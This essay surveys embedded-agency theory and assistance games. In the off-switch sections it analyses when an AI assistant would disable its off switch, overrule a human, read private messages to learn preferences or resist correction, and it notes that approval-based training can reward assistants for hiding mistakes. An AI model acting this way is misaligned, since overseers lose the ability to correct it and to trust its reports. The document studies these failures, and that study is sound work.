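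Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with a longer list is a different agent, which we would then have to add as well. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small case where this process stops. Two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each believes the other will cooperate until some step t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is another policy of the same kind, so each player's hypotheses can include the other's actual policy. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list.

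AIXI also can't represent changes to itself. When it plans, it assumes it will choose all its later actions by the same formula. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that it can't predict, even in principle, that people will give it new code. The closest it can get is a hypothesis in which the environment ignores its later actions. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory.

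### When the environment reads the function

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a robot applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the robot's code and hires only robots that wouldn't steal. The robot scores 0 if it isn't hired, 2 if it is hired and guards the goods, and 3 if it is hired and steals them.

| What the robot would do if hired | Hired? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
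| Guard | Yes | 2 |
| Steal | No | 0 |

Guarding is better if we compare whole agent functions, but stealing is better if we compare actions after the robot has been hired, because it scores 3 instead of 2. The two ways of defining rationality agreed earlier because changing the agent's action after a percept sequence s couldn't affect the probability of s. Here, changing the action after "you're hired" from guarding to stealing lowers the probability of being hired from 1 to 0, so a robot that follows the textbook rule of taking the best action after every percept sequence never gets the job.

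The robot can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose it normally guards but steals at random 1% of the time, and the interviewer overlooks this. It averages 2.01 and observes that stealing pays 3. If it then decides to always steal, it won't get the next job. The robot measured the effect of an unpredictable theft, which differs from the effect of being a robot that steals.

If we compare whole functions, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. This follows from Orseau and Ring's observation that for any agent, there is an environment that reads its code and always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. We can still average over environments, but the best function then depends on how likely we think each program is to meet such an environment.

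Copies cause a different problem. In the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If we change one player's program and leave its twin's alone, defecting always scores one point more than cooperating. If we change the program that both run, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. "Choose the best function" doesn't specify which comparison to make. That depends on whether we count the twin as part of the agent or part of the environment.

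### Choosing from the inside

A designer can compare programs by imagining each in the same world. An embedded agent has only its own program, and what it will do is another fact about the world. If it is certain that it will take a $10 note, the probability that it takes a $5 note instead is 0, so its expected winnings given that it takes the $5 are 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse than this. In their *five-and-ten problem*, the agent knows its own code and gets whichever note it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, it takes the $5 if it searches for long enough:

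1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".
2. If P is provable, the agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, any statement with that property is provable. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

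The agent's reasoning is valid, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. People have no trouble choosing the larger note, so they must be doing something this formalism doesn't capture. Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do often doesn't help, because a robot that thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits will expect turning right to go badly.

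Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four connected problems. An embedded agent has to make decisions without standing outside the world, model a world larger than itself, trust the improved versions of itself that it builds, and keep its own parts from pursuing conflicting goals. Demski and Garrabrant don't offer a new definition of an optimal agent. They criticise AIXI because they think it leaves out the problems that need explaining, not because it is impractical, since an impractical idealisation can still be useful.

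### Letting the environment run the agent

Orseau and Ring define *space-time embedded intelligence* in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. They then remove this machine, so that the environment runs the code too.

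Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of everything up to step t − 1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

summed over the possible contents πₜ. Here ρ is a model of the environment, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most *l* bits, with the highest value V(π₁). The formula contains no separate actions or percepts, because both are now just changes to the world.

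One of their examples is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The designer fills in one square region of the grid, and utility is 1 for each step in which a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Other patterns may drift in and destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The program may have to detect and avoid such patterns, but it doesn't need to represent the utility function.

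This is close to bounded optimality, except that the environment supplies the computing power, so nobody has to specify an architecture. As before, a best program always exists because the set of programs is finite. The definition also handles the interview. If ρ includes an interviewer who reads π₁, the program that guards the goods has the higher value. If, under ρ, the world will contain a twin running the same program, cooperating has the higher value.

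The drawback of this definition is that the designer has to choose the program from outside the environment. Orseau and Ring accept this, and say that only those who write the initial program exercise genuine choice. Demski and Garrabrant object that this requires a kind of superintelligent designer, whereas an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to work out how to think. The definition specifies which program a designer with a good model of the world should install, but not how that program should reason.

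Reasoning about oneself is difficult even in simple models. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. Suppose an agent can do an important task today or leave it to tomorrow's version. If it trusts tomorrow's version to get the task done, it concludes that it can safely wait. Each later version reasons the same way, so the task never gets done. Requiring the agent to justify this trust by logical proof runs into Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of the relevant kind can't prove that everything it proves is true.

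### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Another approach keeps AIXI's way of reasoning but lets the agent's hypotheses contain agents like itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the necessary tool in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle.

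This would lead to a contradiction if the oracle had to answer deterministically. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the answer is "yes", M outputs 0, and if it is "no", M outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This equals the query's threshold p, where the rules allow any answer. No other probability works. For example, if the oracle answered "yes" 70% of the time, M would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the rules would then require the oracle to answer "no" every time.

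An agent can use the same device to choose between two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1. It specifies a machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the two values, then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the actions are equally good, either answer is acceptable. An optimal agent is then itself a machine with access to the oracle, so it can appear in another agent's hypotheses.

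Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the optimal policies for agents whose hypotheses come from that set. Each agent can therefore assign a positive probability to the policies the other agents actually follow. They also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate its answers.

This recovers much, but not all, of the theory. An agent with a dogmatic prior can still avoid a harmless action forever. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain much by changing only its own policy. In the one-round Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. The oracle lets an agent predict its twin, but the agent still treats the twin's choice as independent of its own.

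### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this agent, which they call *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Joint AIXI uses a single universal prior over the whole interaction history and plans with the resulting predictions.

A problem is that the agent's own actions now change how much it believes each hypothesis. Suppose joint AIXI has only two hypotheses, with equal weight:

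- *Copying:* the actions are coin tosses, and each percept repeats the action before it.
- *Script:* every action and percept is 1, except that the tenth percept is 0.

The agent takes action 1 ten times, and the first nine percepts are 1. Those ten actions had a probability of 1/1,024 under *Copying* and 1 under *Script*, so before the tenth percept the agent favours *Script* by 1,024 to 1 and expects a 0. An agent that learns only from percepts would still consider the two hypotheses equally likely, because both have predicted every percept correctly.

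In this example, the problem ends with the tenth percept. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with the full universal prior, it can last forever. In an environment that returns each action as the next percept, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer for some infinite sequence of actions, while ordinary AIXI's predictions do so for every sequence.

The result depends on the fact that the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them at each step so that they sum to 1, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also assume that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. So they have shown that a guarantee is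 missing, but not that the agent would behave badly.

They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach that may be underappreciated. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would deal with improving its own code.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its environment together. It learns from its own actions as well as its percepts, and it evaluates an action by asking what the universe is probably like if it takes that action. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the agent gives the four possible outcomes these probabilities before it chooses:

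| Agent, other player | Agent's reward | Choices linked | Choices independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 40% | 25% |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 10% | 25% |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 40% | 25% |

If the choices are linked, cooperating makes it 80% likely that the other player cooperates, for an expected reward of 1.6. Defecting has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If the choices are independent, the expected reward is 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so the agent defects. With these rewards, the agent cooperates whenever it expects the other player to match its choice with probability above 75%.

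Meulemans and colleagues argue that such links are common, because many agents share an origin or have found similar solutions to similar problems. They prove that every universal prior contains such links. If an agent takes 50 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 100, but two agents that run the same code take only slightly more than 50.

To let a universe contain agents that make predictions about it, they use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own predictive model. Over time, their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe.

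This notion of optimality is weaker than it sounds because, as with AIXI, those beliefs can stay wrong about actions the agent never takes. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse, since an agent may believe that merely departing from its usual policy would show that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Treating actions as evidence also faces an old objection. Suppose robots from a faulty batch tend to move slowly and to break down. A robot that doesn't know its batch may hurry to avoid evidence that it is faulty, even though hurrying would not fix a fault.

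The theory's agents are incomputable, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an embedded agent can safely change its own goals or decision procedure.

### When the separation is good enough

The separation assumption does little harm for a robot vacuum cleaner, because nothing in the room reads the robot's program or runs a copy of it. The ordinary formalism can also represent some kinds of damage. For example, if the robot falls down the stairs at step 3, we can describe an environment in which its actions have no effect from then on.

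We can estimate how much the approximation lowers an agent's score. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the environment reacts to the agent's code with probability δ, which is the same for every program. When the environment doesn't react, the ordinary model is exact. A program that is best according to the ordinary model then scores at most δ below the truly best program. If δ is one in a thousand, a designer can safely ignore the difference. In the interview, δ is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss.

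Orseau and Ring criticize the separation of agent and environment but call it a successful working hypothesis. They concede that their own framework could be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one if its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment.

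A modeller can also use the separation without believing that the agent is outside the world. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) does this with *Cartesian frames*, which are tables with a row for each option the agent has and a column for each state the environment could be in. Each cell contains the whole resulting world, including the agent.

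The approximation is worst where copies and predictions are common. Meulemans and colleagues expect this to matter for AI agents built on shared foundation models. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model in the same market, it can't work out the best policy for one copy by treating the other 999 as fixed, because any change to the model changes them all.

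## What if the agent does not know the utility function it should maximise?

Perfect rationality, bounded optimality and AIXI all start from a utility function or reward signal and concern how best to maximise it. Russell now thinks this is the wrong place to start. He calls building machines to optimise a fixed, known objective the *standard model* of AI, and writes that despite its achievements it "is a mistake". He argues the case at length in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, and again in the essay *If We Succeed* (2022). The opening chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* also has a section on the subject, called "Beneficial machines".

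### Why a fixed objective becomes dangerous

Outside artificial settings such as board games, people can rarely write down everything they care about. A weak machine with an incomplete objective can't do much harm, but a more capable one finds more extreme ways to score well and may act early to stop anyone from interfering. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so it can clean it up again is a harmless example. In slides hosted by TU Wien, Russell gives the example of a social media algorithm that maximises clicks, which it can do by making people more predictable.

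A small omission from an agent's objective can do more harm as the agent becomes more capable. In an invented example, a robot scores x points for cleaning with power x, but its owner also dislikes noise, so the true value to the owner is x − x²/20. The robot maximises its score by cleaning with as much power as it can reach. Its value to the owner is 3.75 if that limit is 5, 5 if it is 10, zero if it is 20, and −15 if it is 30.

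The danger of an incomplete objective depends on what it leaves out and how much the machine can affect. Russell accepts the standard model where people can completely specify the objectives relevant to the machine's scope of action. He objects that AI researchers copied their definition of machine intelligence from the human one, in which people are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives. He would rather have machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, which are in us and not in the machines.

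### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a formal model, now called an *assistance game*. Russell is one of the four authors. The game has these parts:

- a set of states, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and both players' actions
- a set of actions for the human and a set for the machine
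- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, and a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on it
- a prior P₀(s, θ) over starting states and preferences, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share a reward function. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

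| Rational agent | Machine in an assistance game |
| --- | --- |
| utility function U, fixed in advance | utility function U_θ, where only the human knows θ |
| prior over environments, p(E) | joint prior over environments and preferences, p(E, θ) |
| percepts are evidence about the environment | the human's actions are also evidence about θ |
| chooses a to maximise E[U \| s, a] | chooses a to maximise E[U_θ \| s, a] |

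The machine is still an expected-utility maximiser. Once we fix how the human behaves for each θ, the human becomes part of the environment, and θ becomes a fact that the sensors don't show, like the dirt in the other square of the vacuum world. The value of the machine's agent function f is then

V(f) = Σ p(E, θ) U_θ(f, E),

summed over environments and preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that even the problem of finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem for one agent with partial information. If there are 8 states and 3 possible values of θ, that agent faces 24 hidden states. The machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

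If a machine can never get evidence about which utility function is correct, its uncertainty makes no difference. It can average the possible utility functions and maximise the result, as the standard model recommends. Uncertainty matters when the machine can get such evidence while it is running. Dewey's value learner also used information of this kind, but he left open what counts as evidence about utility. An assistance game includes a model of how the human chooses actions, so the machine can treat those actions as evidence.

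The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. In his slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell works through the case of a person who values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar, and considers every split equally likely. The person moves first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

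- If the person makes two staples, they earn $1.02, the most they can earn alone. A robot that assumes they are simply maximising their own earnings estimates a staple's value at 75 cents and makes 90 of them. The total is $46.92.
- If the person makes one of each, they earn $1.00. The robot can infer that they value the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each. The total is $51.00.

The person gives up two cents and gains more than four dollars. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this, because it assumes that people act as if nobody were watching.

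### The off-switch example

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers ask whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

*Human Compatible* illustrates the answer with a software assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant thinks that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

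- **Act at once.** The average value of booking is 10. Disabling the off switch and then booking comes to the same thing.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Let Alice decide.** With probability 0.6 the booking has a positive value, which averages 30, and she approves it. Otherwise she switches the assistant off. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is worth 8 points more than booking, because it avoids a 40% chance of an outcome that averages −20. If interrupting Alice reduced utility, the assistant should ask only if the reduction was at most 8 points.

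Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the machine's other options. It is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more certain:

| Possible values of the booking | Act at once | Let Alice decide | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
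| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.33 | 3.33 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the fourth row the assistant is uncertain about the value but certain that the booking won't hurt Alice, so it gains nothing by asking. The fourth edition's opening chapter overstates the result when it calls uncertainty about the human objective necessary and sufficient for a machine to welcome an off switch. The fourth row shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient, and it isn't necessary because a designer could reward a machine for switching off.

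The result holds only if the machine treats Alice's answer as evidence. If it assumed that she said "no" at random half the time, letting her decide would be worth 5, and it would book without asking.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the stakes. Letting her decide is then worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e,

which falls below 10 when e exceeds about 31%. An assistant that is certain the booking is worth 10 stops asking as soon as e is above zero. This can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

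Mistakes matter less if people make them mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who approves a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 10, Alice misjudges a plan worth 10 about 27% of the time but a plan worth 40 less than 2% of the time. Over the original range she is wrong 13.7% of the time, and asking her is worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes but was equally likely to misjudge any plan, asking her would be worth 14.4.

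Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small error rate can remove the incentive to ask. If the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, acting at once is worth 40 and asking a perfect judge is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make the assistant book without asking. At an error rate of 2%, the booking's expected value is still about 2.8 after she says "no", so an assistant that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would overrule her.

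Neth's objection is that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't specify the right objective, and now they have to specify the right prior. One reply is to choose a prior that takes disasters seriously. Suppose the plan is worth 40 with probability 99% and −2,000 with probability 1%:

| Prior over the plan's value | Act at once | Let Alice decide | Machine stops asking when e exceeds |
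| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| evenly spread, −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| evenly spread, −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |
| 99% worth 40, 1% worth −2,000 | 19.6 | 39.6 − 59.6e | 34% |

A small chance of catastrophe restores most of the assistant's deference, even though it is 99% sure that the plan is good. This works only if the designer has included that chance. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, especially when it has many options.

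Neth also notes that the theorem assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that follow Buchak's risk-weighted rule sometimes refuse free information. The off-switch result therefore identifies a reason to defer but falls well short of guaranteeing deference. The strength of that reason depends on the machine's prior, its decision rule and its model of the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that, when the human has bounded rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its off switch alone.

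### A machine that has learned all it expects to learn

As the assistant learns about Alice, it moves down the table of narrowing ranges until it has no reason to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It does little harm if the assistant has learned her preferences correctly. But if none of its hypotheses is right, it can become confident in the best of them and treat her protests as mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) re-examines deference, assuming that the first version of an advanced system may contain such errors, and argues that the system should accept correction anyway.

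A machine may stop deferring long before it has finished learning the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the off switch is the only source of information about the objective. Suppose Alice errs 10% of the time, so asking her is worth 15.4. If the assistant could disable the switch and learn her exact preferences from her private messages, it would expect a value of 18.

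Defenders can reply that a machine in a changing world would seldom be certain about everything people want, because new plans keep raising new questions about their preferences. The designer can also reserve some probability for the hypothesis that the machine has misunderstood its user. Both replies help, and uncertainty does give the designer time to correct a bad model of human preferences. But the designer still needs to give the machine a good model, and the machine needs a way to recognise evidence that it has misunderstood.

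### Learning from people who are irrational, numerous and changeable

Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that treating biased people as rational apart from random noise can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and relying on the prior. Identifying the right type of bias helps, even if the estimate of its size is wrong. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that reward inference is highly sensitive to many plausible errors in the model of behaviour.

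Human error also creates a conflict between helping and obeying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. Suppose someone gives a robot three independent orders about the same choice, each correct 80% of the time. Following the majority instead of the latest order raises the robot's accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, but it means disobeying the latest order in 16% of cases. Because a robot's model of a person may be wrong, Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

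Even a robot with a correct list of possible goals can be impossible to correct if it interprets people too literally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building game in which a person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 75% sure that the person wants B.

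1. The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants A always puts the block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time.
2. Seeing a block at the side raises the probability of A from 25% to only 40%, so the robot goes on to finish B.
3. A block on top fits only B, so that doesn't help either. No move gets the person shape A.

The robot does better if it assumes that the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted B could make that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side indicates A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an exact solution for a class of games in which one action can reveal the goal. Exact solutions are still intractable in general.

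With several users, the machine also has to weigh their preferences against each other, and each user may have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose plan A is worth 4 to Alice and nothing to Bob, while plan B is worth 6 to Bob and nothing to Alice. A machine that maximises the total should choose B, but if Alice convinces it that A is worth 10 to her, it chooses A. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that impossibility theorems from voting theory can apply here. It studies a game in which people reveal their preferences through their own choices before the machine acts. To mislead the machine, a person then has to choose something worse for themselves, which reduces the temptation.

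The original game also treats θ as fixed, but people's preferences change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also warns that the machine might mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends the framework to open-ended goals that evolve during a conversation. However, a model that allows preferences to change still needs a way to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation.

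### Solving assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only toy versions of this problem, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house in a small Minecraft world, and an assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1.

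An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses about where to put blocks early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare plans. To train it, they needed a simulated human. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and added planning so that it built at a realistic speed. They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that predicts what the human will do next and another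 that also imitates an expert helper:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the human | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest. This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a vast number of goals. But the players had an exact blueprint of what they wanted, and the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off.

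Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would describe the user's task. A coding assistant's reward could depend on tests that the user never sees, which would give it a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. Training on human approval doesn't give it that reason. It can also reward the assistant for hiding its mistakes, much as a robot that maximises Clean readings gains by taping over its sensor.

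*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model assistants that can ask users what they mean. The assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulated user in the test, which makes the test fairer than if the model were perfect. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions in which the human's private goal can change from round to round. It gives efficient learning algorithms for both players and compares the players' total reward with a fixed fraction of the total reward from the best pair of policies.

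*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that does not infer the programmer's goals. It learns to write only the text that a language model can easily predict, such as boilerplate, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This makes it less vulnerable to wrong assumptions about what the programmer wants, but it also cannot give help that depends on understanding the goal.
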